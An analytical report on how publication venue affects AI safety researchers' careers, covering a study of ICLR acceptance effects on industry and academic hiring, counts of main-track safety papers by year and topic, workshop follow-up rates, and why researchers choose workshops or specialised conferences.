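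The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's careers changed:

effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*R*₂ − *R*₁)

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the shares of accepted authors who worked at one of the six firms before and after the conference, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the same shares for rejected authors. The share rose by about 7.0 percentage points for accepted authors and 4.6 for rejected authors, so the effect was 2.4 points. Subtracting the rejected authors' change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a hiring boom.

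The calculation assumes that the two groups' careers would have changed by the same amount if ICLR had rejected everyone. That is hard to believe of the groups as they stood. The most common score on a paper averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected authors, where 6 means "marginally accept". Accepted authors were also slightly younger and more likely to be students or postdocs.

The researchers therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones. They estimated each author's chance of acceptance, *p*, from several characteristics:

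- the paper's most common score, its lowest score and its number of authors;
- the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education;
- the author's earlier publications, and their jobs over the previous three years.

The researchers then counted each rejected author *p*/(1 − *p*) times, where *p* is the paper's chance of acceptance. A rejected author whose paper had a 75% chance counted as three people, and one whose paper had a 20% chance counted as a quarter of a person. They chose these weights so that the two groups had the same averages on these characteristics, including a most common score of 6.3.

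After this step, the analysis needs only the weaker assumption that authors with the same scores and similar histories would have had parallel careers without the ICLR decision. This is plausible because reviewing involves luck, and many rejected authors with high scores could easily have been accepted.

### Moves to large technology firms

Acceptance raised the share of authors at the six firms by an average of 4.4 percentage points over the next three years, on top of the rise of about 3.5 points among comparable rejected authors. Acceptance therefore more than doubled the increase.

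| Position in the year before the conference | Authors | Effect before reweighting | Effect after reweighting | 95% range after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,666 | 2.4 points | 4.4 points | 1.5 to 7.2 |
| Student or postdoc | 3,082 | 3.1 points | 5.7 points | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Other academic job | 1,313 | 1.3 points | 1.7 points | −0.2 to 3.6 |
| Job at another company | 1,271 | 0.8 points | 4.2 points | −1.6 to 9.9 |

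The ranges come from the study's standard errors. They are wide because the estimates depend mostly on the rejected authors with high scores, who were fairly few. The true ranges are probably wider, because the study calculated its standard errors as if each author were a separate case. An accepted paper had about five authors, who all received the same decision and often worked together.

For students and postdocs, the effect grew from 4.3 points one year after the conference to 9.4 points after three years. So one early paper could make a lasting difference, perhaps because a first job at a large firm leads to others.

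An earlier study by Wu, one of the three researchers, found a similar pattern. *Reveal or Conceal?* followed more than 40,000 computer scientists with doctorates. Those who published at a conference were twice as likely to move to a top technology firm the next year as similar coworkers who didn't. But the comparison doesn't include rejected papers, and the people who published may simply have been better researchers.

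### Tenure-track posts

Among students and postdocs, women whose papers ICLR accepted were about 4 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track post in the year of the conference, and about 7 points more likely over the next one to two years. Men had no such gain. Seven points is a lot, since only 13% of people with doctorates in the study's wider data had a tenure-track post the year after graduating.

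However, the finding depends on few people. Without reweighting, the gain for women was also about 7 points, which is about 15 of the 218 women with accepted papers in that sample.

Women made up 24% of the students and postdocs. If the effect on men was zero, the average effect for the whole group was about 1.7 points, well below the 5.7 points for large firms.

Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women could explain the difference. Or the men may have had just as many academic offers and turned them down. The study records the jobs people took, not the offers they received, and men with accepted papers moved in greater numbers to the large firms, where pay is usually higher. The lack of an effect on men is therefore weak evidence that hiring committees ignored the paper.

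The study also followed people for only three years, which is a short time in an academic career. Someone who first submits in the second year of a five-year doctorate will usually be finishing it or starting a postdoc when the follow-up ends, and any help the paper gives with a faculty application comes later. The study may therefore have missed much of the academic benefit for both men and women.

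The researchers also looked at first jobs in their wider data, without comparing accepted and rejected papers. Among 81,225 people with doctorates, each AI conference paper before graduation was associated with a 0.08-percentage-point lower chance of a tenure-track post, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Each paper in another area of computer science was associated with a 0.19-point higher chance, or only about two points for ten extra papers.

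This pattern suggests that counting AI papers is a poor way to predict who becomes a professor. It doesn't mean that departments prefer papers on databases to papers on neural networks, since AI researchers have unusually good alternatives to a university job, and people who want to work in industry may choose AI in the first place.

### Whether hidden differences explain the results

Reweighting can only balance what the researchers measured. After reweighting, accepted papers still had an average score 0.38 points higher, because the weights used the most common and lowest scores but not the average. Area chairs also read the papers and the authors' replies, and may notice strengths that the scores don't reflect. If employers notice the same strengths, some of the benefit that the study attributes to acceptance comes from the quality of the work.

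Prestige could have a similar effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that borderline papers without an author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than others with the same scores. Almost all of the gap was among papers with a preprint that could reveal who wrote them. Their estimates start in 2021, but Huang reviews earlier work that also reported institutional bias at ICLR between 2017 and 2020. The weights cover an author's level of education but apparently not their university's prestige.

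The 1.6-point difference in acceptance can't explain much of the estimated effect of 4.4 points. Even if authors from top institutions were ten points more likely to move to a large firm regardless of ICLR's decision, the difference would add less than a fifth of a point to the estimate.

As a check, the researchers matched 1,263 accepted authors one-to-one with comparable rejected authors and got similar, though less precise, results. They also found that accepted authors were no more likely than rejected authors to report a full-time job, so the effect doesn't seem to come from successful people updating their profiles more often.

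NeurIPS accidentally ran a cleaner test in 2021, when it sent 882 randomly chosen papers to two committees each. The chairs normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, so these papers had two chances. NeurIPS accepted 34% of them and 26% of the others. Comparing the later careers of the two groups of authors would require no assumptions about scores or prestige. But because the acceptance rates differed by only 8 points, a 4.4-point effect of acceptance would produce a gap of about 0.35 points between the groups, which is too small to detect with 882 papers.

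### What follows for workshop and specialised-conference papers

The study compares having a main-track paper accepted with having one rejected. It has no group of authors who chose a workshop, SaTML, AIES or FAccT instead, so it offers some evidence about *m*, the career weight of a main-track paper in the earlier calculation about where to submit, but none about *s*, the weight of a specialised one. Its wider publication records don't help with *s* either, because they cover the conferences that CSRankings uses, which don't include SaTML, AIES or FAccT.

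Some of the rejected authors probably had workshop papers. In its *Conference Track* call for 2018, ICLR promised to invite some rejected papers to a separate workshop track if they stood out for originality. It sent 90 papers there that year and rejected another 496 outright, according to Paper Copilot, so about 15% of the papers turned away from the main track had a place in a workshop. Other authors may have found a workshop on their own. If these papers helped their authors' careers, the study slightly understates the gain from a main-track paper over no paper.

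Later publication matters more. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 of them, about a third, at other venues. These included 72 at AAAI's main conference, 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

A larger share of ICLR's rejected papers left some later trace. Wang (2026) could verify later citations for 69.8% of eligible rejections from 2017 to 2024 in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, and Ibrahim and colleagues matched a similar share of borderline rejections to a later record. A trace can be just a preprint, so these figures don't conflict with the lower one for NeurIPS.

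The study therefore measures the benefit of being accepted now rather than rejected now, and rejected papers are often accepted somewhere else later. If a third of the rejected authors soon published the same work at an equally good venue, the effect of having such a paper, compared with never having one, would be about 6.6 points rather than 4.4. If ICLR rejects a safety researcher's paper and another main track accepts it the next year, the researcher loses less than the full value of a main-track paper.

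Some of the benefit may come from attending the conference. Students and postdocs with accepted papers were about one percentage point more likely to join one of ICLR's smaller corporate sponsors within a year. The researchers found no such increase for companies that sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after. A workshop paper might provide a little of this benefit, because presenting it also brings the author to the conference.

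The estimates may not describe the present job market. The study follows people only until 2023, and main-track papers have become far more common since it began. ICLR accepted 337 papers in 2018 and 3,704 in 2025. More candidates now have at least one main-track paper, so having one is probably less of a distinction.

The study also provides little evidence about experienced researchers. It measures the effect of an author's first ICLR submission, and a fifth or tenth main-track paper presumably adds less. It doesn't examine tenure decisions or distinguish first authors from their co-authors. Welsh and other recruiters look for first authors, who may well gain more than the average of 4.4 points.

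It also does not single out safety papers. Most of the AI research in its data concerns subjects such as computer vision and predates large language models.

ICLR's 2018 workshop track would allow a more direct test than the existing study, which can't compare people with a workshop paper to people without one. Researchers could compare people whose papers were among the 90 invited with people whose papers had similar scores but weren't invited. The sample would be small, and the organisers' preference for original work would bias the comparison in favour of workshops.

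## Where safety papers appear and what becomes of workshop papers

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted a total of nine safety papers in 2019, while ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. A lot of safety work still appears elsewhere, but nobody has counted enough of it to say whether it is more than half of all safety work.

### The main tracks

Both figures come from a 2026 count of all 55,794 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability (which includes truthfulness and explainability), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

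| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share of the total | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Conference growth explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

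The definition of safety probably matters more. Attacks on image classifiers were already widely studied by 2019, and *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) reports that the most-cited paper from ICLR 2018 is about resisting them. The model classified only nine papers from 2019 as safety, so it must have put most such work in another class. Its input was also only titles and abstracts, and authors may now write "safety" in an abstract where they once would have written "robustness". This change of vocabulary could explain some of the hundredfold increase, but hardly all of it.

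### Topics

The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics. The six largest account for 89% of the papers.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided) | 164 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
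| Control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried) | 9 |
| Model organisms (models with a deliberate flaw for researchers to study) | 5 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

A student working on interpretability can point to hundreds of main-track papers on the subject, compared with nine for a student working on control. Some of the numbers are small because the topics are new. Counting each paper under only one topic also hides some work, since a paper that tests an interpretability method on a model organism might count only as interpretability.

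Policy is different because it isn't a new topic and can be published elsewhere. FAccT accepted 30 papers on law and policy in 2026, more than the three main tracks accepted in eight years of safety papers on policy and governance. Not all 30 would count as safety papers, but for governance research it is still close to true that safety work appears outside the main tracks.

### Who writes main-track safety papers

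The count also covered papers' links to dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders, using a list that included the safety work of the large AI companies. A program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for the listed names, and a language model checked the matches.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the share was also higher across 2019 to 2025 as a whole, when roughly a third of the safety papers had a link. Correcting for the estimated 10% of affiliations that the search missed would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

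The dedicated organisations are publishing more than ever, but researchers with no visible tie to them have increased their output much faster, from four papers to about 800. Main tracks may therefore now publish plenty of safety research while people from the safety community still send much of theirs to workshops. That would put a candidate from that community who has only workshop papers at a disadvantage, because a department that wants a safety researcher can now choose among many people with main-track papers.

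MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation. Google DeepMind led 42 but had an author on 107. A main-track paper is therefore a realistic aim for someone in a fellowship.

### Specialised conferences and other venues

The best figures for SaTML, AIES and FAccT come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which examines how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers.

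| Venue | Papers collected | Safety or ethics papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 890 | 814 | 91% |
| AIES | 583 | 535 | 92% |
| SaTML | 130 | 112 | 86% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 6% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 406 | 5% |
| AAAI's main conference | 14,137 | 779 | 6% |
| Language-processing conferences | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4% |

The three specialised conferences published 1,461 of these papers, and the three main tracks published 2,046. Almost half appeared elsewhere, mostly at conferences on language processing.

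Roytburg and Miller don't give separate counts of safety and ethics papers for each venue. Ethics papers probably dominate at FAccT, whose founding subjects are fairness and accountability, and at AIES, which has "ethics" in its name. If so, the specialised conferences publish a smaller share of safety papers than the 23% they publish of safety and ethics papers combined. SaTML is the closest of the three to technical safety research, but it is tiny.

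The study's data are incomplete for both AIES and the main tracks. AIES accepted 712 papers from 2020 to 2025, so the study's collection of 583 must lack much of the 2025 meeting. More is missing from the main tracks, because the study has no papers from ICML or NeurIPS in 2025, when safety papers were multiplying there. The keyword search also missed 9% of safety papers and 20% of ethics papers in a test on hand-labelled examples.

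The 2026 count found 576 safety papers in the main tracks from 2020 to 2024, compared with 2,046 in almost the same programmes here. Ethics papers explain some of the difference, and a broader definition of safety probably explains the rest. Anyone who quotes a single number for the size of the field should give the definition used.

In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. A safety researcher who publishes at FAccT may therefore gain readers but few potential letter writers from the safety side. The divide is partial, since half of those authors had publication records that mixed the two fields' keywords.

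Other outlets for safety papers keep appearing. AAAI's 2026 conference had a special track on AI alignment, which dblp (2026) lists in the proceedings. Roytburg and Miller published their study at IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI that neither count covers.

### Workshops and informal outlets

Neither count includes non-archival workshop papers, preprints or blog posts. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) accepted 93 papers, a quarter as many as the 370 safety papers in all three main tracks that year. ICML and NeurIPS have nine workshops in 2026 whose titles clearly concern safety, alignment, interpretability or AI governance. If each accepted 93 papers, the total would be 837, close to the 999 safety papers in the main tracks of ICLR and ICML. This is a guess based on one workshop, which may have been unusually large. The papers from this year's NeurIPS workshops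 have not been presented yet, since the workshops run from 11 to 13 December in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

Adding the two numbers would count some research twice, because some workshop papers are early versions of main-track papers. The 2024 workshop allowed submissions that were under review elsewhere, as long as no peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted them.

The only evidence on informal outlets is impressionistic. The essay *you should go to ml conferences* guesses that the large conferences offer two to three times as much relevant safety work as the channels safety researchers usually follow online. Its author was urging those researchers to attend, and considers about a third of the best papers at one ICML relevant to safety or alignment.

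In 2019, most safety papers probably appeared outside the main conference tracks. Whether that is still true in 2026 depends on how many workshop papers and blog posts one counts, though it is probably no longer true of papers on interpretability or alignment training.

### What becomes of a workshop paper

*What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, which a researcher in machine learning security wrote for a student, describes three common cases. Most often, authors present early work at a workshop and submit a full version to a conference later. This can take years, and the full version of the author's own 2020 workshop paper still wasn't online. Others stop at the workshop, perhaps because conferences keep rejecting the paper or someone else publishes the idea first. The author left one paper at the workshop stage because, after ChatGPT's release, it would have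 needed more experiments to interest a conference. Sometimes authors shorten a paper that a conference has already accepted and present it at a workshop to reach the audience there.

Nobody seems to have measured how common each case is among safety papers. The closest study is from human–computer interaction. *Tracking the follow-up of work in progress papers* (Mubin, Arsalan and Al Mahmud, 2017) followed 546 short papers from the 2010 and 2011 meetings of the CHI and HRI conferences. Authors presented these papers as posters, and CHI accepted about 40% of short submissions, compared with 20% of full papers.

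By 2017, 243 papers (45%) had never been cited by their own authors. Some of these authors had continued the work without citing the original paper. The researchers checked 75 of the 243 papers by searching their authors' later publications, and found a possible follow-up to 21. If that sample is typical, about a third of all the papers had no follow-up from their authors.

Not all of the other two thirds became full papers. Among 74 papers examined more closely, fewer than half of the authors' later citations came from work that built on the original, and nearly all the rest cited it only as background. Full papers at CHI cited the 384 short CHI papers just 35 times, so fewer than one in ten short papers became full CHI papers, unless many authors didn't cite their earlier version. Those that did took about 1.6 years on average.

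Authors abandon finished work about as often. Mubin and colleagues quote an earlier study by Wainer and Valle in which authors never again cited 44% of their full conference papers in computer science. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) reports that about 26% of conference papers in a survey of 200 later appeared in journals. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, or just over half. It is therefore ordinary for a workshop paper to have no sequel, and a committee shouldn't take the lack of one as a sign of unusually weak work.

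Safety workshop papers probably reach a main track sooner and more often than CHI's posters reached the full programme. Many are complete eight- or nine-page papers already submitted to NeurIPS, which may accept them within a few months of the workshop.

### What a trace of one workshop could show

The 93 papers from the 2024 workshop are public, and enough time has passed for most full versions to have appeared. Someone could search for each title and its authors on OpenReview and DBLP, and compare submission dates to see which version came first. They would also have to read the papers, because text-matching software can miss follow-ups. Mubin and colleagues tried it on 18 genuine follow-ups, and half of them shared less than 5% of their text with the original.

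With 93 papers, the result would be fairly imprecise. If half of them had reached a main track, the plausible range for similar workshops would be about 40% to 60%.

It also wouldn't show that the workshop had helped. Suppose authors submit each paper to three main tracks in turn. The first accepts it with a probability of 25%, and each later one with a probability of 15%, which was the chance that a paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee in 2021 had with the other. The share eventually accepted is

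1 − (0.75 × 0.85 × 0.85) ≈ 46%

Repeated submission alone could therefore get almost half the papers into a main track. This estimate may be low, since authors usually improve a paper between attempts. Detecting an effect of the workshop would require comparing these papers with similar ones that never went to a workshop.

### Citations

*The State of NLP Literature* (2019) found that workshop papers in language processing are cited somewhat more than papers at conferences below the top tier. But workshops in that field usually publish their papers in a permanent archive, which makes them easier to find and cite than a PDF on a workshop's website. Length also affects citations. At the field's main conference, long papers get almost three times as many as short ones, so a four-page workshop paper might get fewer citations than a nine-page main-track paper regardless of where it appeared.

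A few workshop papers are very highly cited. *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, appeared in ICLR's workshop track in 2017 and had 7,407 citations by December 2025. Only two of the papers listed for ICLR that year had more. It is a safety paper by many definitions, since it concerns attacks on machine learning systems. Such a paper would satisfy any written rule that lets citations make up for venue.

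The typical paper is a better guide for a student. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* reports a median of 12 citations for papers that ICLR accepted as posters and one for those it rejected. Many of the papers are recent, which keeps both medians low. Workshop papers that never reach a conference may have citation counts closer to those of the rejected papers, but no figures cover them separately.

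Google Scholar tends to merge the workshop and main-track versions of a paper, and the student is advised that "you can't go wrong with citing the conference version". Judging workshops only by the papers still listed under their names therefore understates their influence.

### Why one piece of research should count once

Suppose a candidate lists four main-track papers and four workshop papers, and each workshop paper is an early version of one of the main-track papers. Counting these as eight pieces of research rather than four would reward the same experiments twice, and would favour people who submit everything to a workshop first over those who wait until a paper is finished.

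The mistake can change a decision. The hypothetical candidate at Colorado Springs reached the required 15 publications with the help of a workshop paper that had 90 outside citations. If that paper had later become one of the candidate's four main-track papers, the committee could still give the bonus for its citations, but it couldn't count the workshop version as a second significant paper. The total would fall from 15 to 13.

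A later paper deserves separate credit when it contains substantially new work. If a two-page note reports one experiment and a full paper later explains the result across several models, someone who read only the note would miss most of the research. The fair solution is to list the two together and say what the second added.

Some authors delete the workshop version of a paper from their CVs once a fuller version is published, so the only workshop papers still listed are those that were never published elsewhere. A committee that knows this custom may assume that main tracks rejected those papers, even when the authors had moved on to another project.

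## Why safety researchers choose workshops and specialised conferences

Safety researchers have reasons other than rejection from a main track for choosing workshops and specialised conferences, though a committee that assumes a workshop-only paper was rejected will sometimes be right. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about their reasons, so the evidence comes from what a few of them have said, from deadlines and submission rules, and from the training programmes where many of them write their first papers. Some of the usual explanations, especially speed, are better reasons for skipping peer review than for preferring a workshop to a main track.

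### Rejection

Main tracks reject roughly three quarters of submissions, so many authors need another venue. For papers rejected from ICLR's main track, the timing makes an ICLR workshop an obvious choice. ICLR announces main-track decisions on 16 December 2026 and suggests a deadline of 1 February 2027 for workshop papers, which gives an author almost seven weeks to prepare a workshop version. The same author can also try the main track at ICML, which lists its next deadline as 22 January.

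Some authors submit to a workshop first, so rejection from a main conference can't explain every workshop paper. NeurIPS workshop papers were due in August 2026, before the main track announced its decisions. Rejection may better explain some SaTML papers, since SaTML's deadline has fallen just after NeurIPS decisions.

Someone could partly check this by counting how many of the safety papers presented at a workshop had already been rejected by ICLR. ICLR keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public with the authors' names attached, as it warns first-time authors in its 2027 call for papers. The count would be a minimum, because it would miss most papers that NeurIPS or ICML had rejected.

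### Speed

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, complained to the news outlet Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is "like three years in the rest of the world" (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told the same reporter that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing.

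Preprints are even faster than workshops. An author can post a result on arXiv or on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. An author can post a preprint and still submit to a main track, so speed is a weak reason to choose a workshop instead.

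Workshops also take longer than their quick decisions suggest. Authors who submitted to a NeurIPS workshop on 29 August 2026 had a decision within a month, but they won't present their posters until mid-December, about fifteen weeks after submitting. ICLR takes just under twelve weeks from its paper deadline to its decisions, and SaTML took eleven for its 2025 meeting, so speed doesn't explain why anyone would choose SaTML over ICLR.

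### A summer project in 2026

An early acceptance can still matter to a student. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supervises fellows at MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers. MATS (2025) scheduled the research phase for his 2026 group from 1 June to 21 August. A fellow who finishes a project there on detecting deception from a model's internal workings might want to apply for a doctorate that autumn.

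| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August 2026 | the project ends |
| 29 August | suggested deadline for NeurIPS workshop papers |
| 18 September | ICLR abstract deadline |
| 25 September | ICLR paper deadline |
| 29 September | last day for NeurIPS workshop decisions |
| 5 to 18 November | ICLR authors see their reviews and reply |
| 11 to 13 December | NeurIPS workshops |
| 16 December | ICLR decisions |
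| 22 January 2027 | ICML paper deadline |

The fellow has eight days to write a workshop paper and then almost four weeks to turn it into an ICLR submission. ICLR allows papers that were also submitted to NeurIPS workshops, because those workshops have no proceedings.

The workshop's reviews may arrive four days after the ICLR deadline. They could still be useful in November, when ICLR lets authors revise their papers and allows a tenth page for new results. Conversations at the poster come too late for those revisions, but if ICLR rejects the paper, the fellow has five weeks to use them in a version for ICML.

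The main career benefit is probably that the workshop decides early. Many American doctoral programmes take applications until early or mid-December. By then the fellow can list an accepted workshop paper, while the ICLR paper is still under review. Candidates for faculty jobs that close in the same weeks are in a similar position.

The workshop paper takes about a week to write, and the fellow also has to pay for registration and a trip to Sydney, Paris or Atlanta. The fellow could instead spend that week on an experiment that raises the paper's chance at ICLR by *d*. If a workshop acceptance adds *w* to the fellow's applications and a main-track paper adds *m*, the workshop is worth the week when *w* is greater than *dm*. For illustration, if *d* is five percentage points, the acceptance has to be worth more than a twentieth of a main-track paper. Welsh, who said that workshops count "maybe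 a little", might still agree that it is. The workshop may also take less extra time than a week, because the workshop paper doubles as a first draft for ICLR.

None of this applies to archival papers at SaTML, AIES or FAccT. If SaTML keeps to its usual calendar, the fellow could submit there in late September, but could not also submit the same paper to ICLR.

A new ICLR rule also gives newcomers a reason to submit elsewhere. For 2027, each author may be on at most one submission where no author has had a paper accepted at a major machine learning venue. ICLR's list of these venues has more than 20 conferences and journals, but it excludes SaTML, AIES, FAccT and all workshops. If two students who have only workshop papers write two papers together without a senior co-author, they can submit only one of the papers to ICLR. The rule wouldn't affect a fellow whose mentor is a co-author and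 has published at ICLR.

### Training programmes

Many newcomers face a similar calendar. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows, the programme's largest, who worked from June to August and presented their research at a closing symposium. MATS reports that NeurIPS workshops accepted an earlier project, from summer 2024, on how models trained on user feedback learn to manipulate people. At London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, teams of three or four write a paper in 13 weeks. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of the programme's 2024 papers, according to *LASR Labs Summer 2025 applications are open*.

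But research often continues after a programme ends. MATS offers extensions of six to twelve months that typically begin about two weeks after the main programme, and has recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants. An extension that begins in early September covers the ICLR deadline. Fellows working with one large group of mentors, from Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere, frequently get funding to finish their projects, which usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. MATS also expects many fellows on its theory track to keep refining their results after the programme. These fellows can use a workshop to present early work that they later develop into a fuller paper.

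LASR Labs' dates also complicate the explanation, as they suggest that programmes send work to workshops partly because of when their projects end. Its summer 2026 programme ran from 20 July to 16 October (Nawab, 2026), so teams had worked for less than six weeks when NeurIPS workshop papers were due. The next programme ends on 9 April 2027, about a month before NeurIPS's main-track deadline if that stays in early May. A spring timetable seems to suit the main track, although only a few papers support this. Nawab reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers, and *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* counts three in the main conference that year.

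Training programmes may also make a workshop paper less impressive. Algoverse (2025), a programme for students, announced that NeurIPS 2025 had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its participants, up from seven papers the year before. Its list groups the papers by workshop, with eight under mechanistic interpretability, but the headline mentions only "NeurIPS". Futurism reports that participants pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, has publicly questioned how the founder could have contributed to more than 100 papers in a year. A professor who has read about this may give less credit to every "NeurIPS workshop" entry, including good safety papers by people with no connection to Algoverse.

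### Audience and feedback

Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that workshops are for "discussion of work in progress and future directions". An undergraduate in AI safety found this true at NeurIPS 2025. In the essay *Reflection*, the student describes conversations at the main conference in which people looked at their badge, asked about their school and supervisor, and lost interest. At the workshops, people talked about the research, and the student followed up with several of them. This is one person's experience, but it makes sense that a narrow topic attracts people who want to discuss it.

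Safety researchers also travel to the large conferences to see each other. More than 300 attended a two-day meeting just before NeurIPS 2025, according to FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Such meetings bring potential readers to the city where the workshops are, but they also let researchers meet without submitting anything.

Written feedback from workshops has become less reliable. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report that submissions to the workshop they chaired grew from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. They checked every paper and review with Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Almost all the 2024 reviews seemed to be written by people. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the full text of 17%.

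Machine-written reviews may also be too generous. Among 24 heavily machine-written papers that received both kinds of review, the machine-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. Pangram assesses only style, so it may flag a review in which a language model only tidied up the reviewer's careful notes. Still, an author who chose the workshop for expert criticism may have received some reviews written by a language model.

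AI-generated reviews are a problem in main conference tracks as well as workshops. Pangram, using a detector it sells, classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. The reviews are therefore a poor reason to prefer either type of venue, and the case for workshops depends on the conversations researchers have there.

Not every author gets those conversations, because the 2026 workshop had room for only about 200 posters and its chairs accepted other good papers as virtual posters. If all 200 places were filled, about 25% of submissions got one, which is close to a main track's acceptance rate. In 2024 the workshop accepted 93 papers, or 65% of submissions. The drop is partly due to an increase in weak papers, and the chairs rejected 59 before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. But a candidate who presented in person in 2026 can fairly say that the workshop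 was harder to get into than most.

### Work that main-track reviewers judge poorly

Some safety research has no experiment or theorem for a main-track reviewer to assess. A paper might propose a liability rule or discuss whose values an AI system should follow. An ICML 2026 workshop on the second topic accepted position papers, policy papers and unfinished work, and covered topics including philosophy and the social sciences, according to the *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker*, an events listing. FAccT and AIES accept finished papers of these kinds.

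Main conferences now have tracks for some of this work. ICML publishes position papers and judges them mainly on whether they make a compelling case, while its main track emphasises novel results. The 2025 position papers it selected for talks included one arguing that AI safety should prioritise the future of work and one on what AI regulation can learn from social media (dblp, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025).

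NeurIPS's first position-paper track, in 2025, was a much less practical alternative. It received nearly 700 papers, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and an initial check, and accepted 40 (NeurIPS, 2025). Its acceptance rate, 8% of the 496, was about a third of the main track's usual rate. The chairs wanted to give a few papers a lot of publicity, and they rejected some technically strong ones as a poor fit. About 35% of reviewers did not respond, and decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadline to submit elsewhere.

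For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) brought the track closer to the main programme, promising the same timetable, a shared pool of reviewers, a wider range of topics and a period for authors to reply to reviewers. To enforce a rule against AI-written papers, the chairs decided to reject 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review and to request evidence of substantial human work for another 123 (NeurIPS, 2026).

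Position-paper tracks weaken the argument that governance research has no venue in machine learning. Unlike most workshops, they also satisfy arXiv's rule on position papers. But a long empirical study of how a court uses an algorithm isn't a position paper, so these tracks don't replace FAccT or AIES for that kind of work.

Researchers can also submit to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts papers all year. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, rather than how important the result is, so it suits careful negative results and replications. TMLR papers can also reach a conference audience, since 64 of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS chose to present in 2026 came from TMLR. ICLR counts TMLR as a major venue, and a department that prefers journals to conferences, as Missouri State does,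 might give a TMLR paper more credit than a conference paper.

TMLR gave each author an annual submission budget after single-author submissions rose 13-fold in a year, according to a comment under Arditi and colleagues' analysis. A single-author paper uses half of its author's budget, and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of each author's. Someone who submits one paper alone can therefore join four nine-author papers in the same year. Active reviewers and editors get twice the budget.

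### Jobs outside universities

Many safety researchers want to work at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute, where no tenure committee will evaluate their papers. The best evidence of what these employers want would be a count of how many 2026 job advertisements ask for publications, and at which venues. The programmes that train researchers for these employers provide less direct evidence.

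LASR Labs tells applicants that the programme will give them "a published result and evidence that you can do research". It counts a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper as a suitable result. It also says hiring managers at safety organisations name research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, among the most important skills. About 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs is advertising itself, but it has little reason to misjudge what employers look for.

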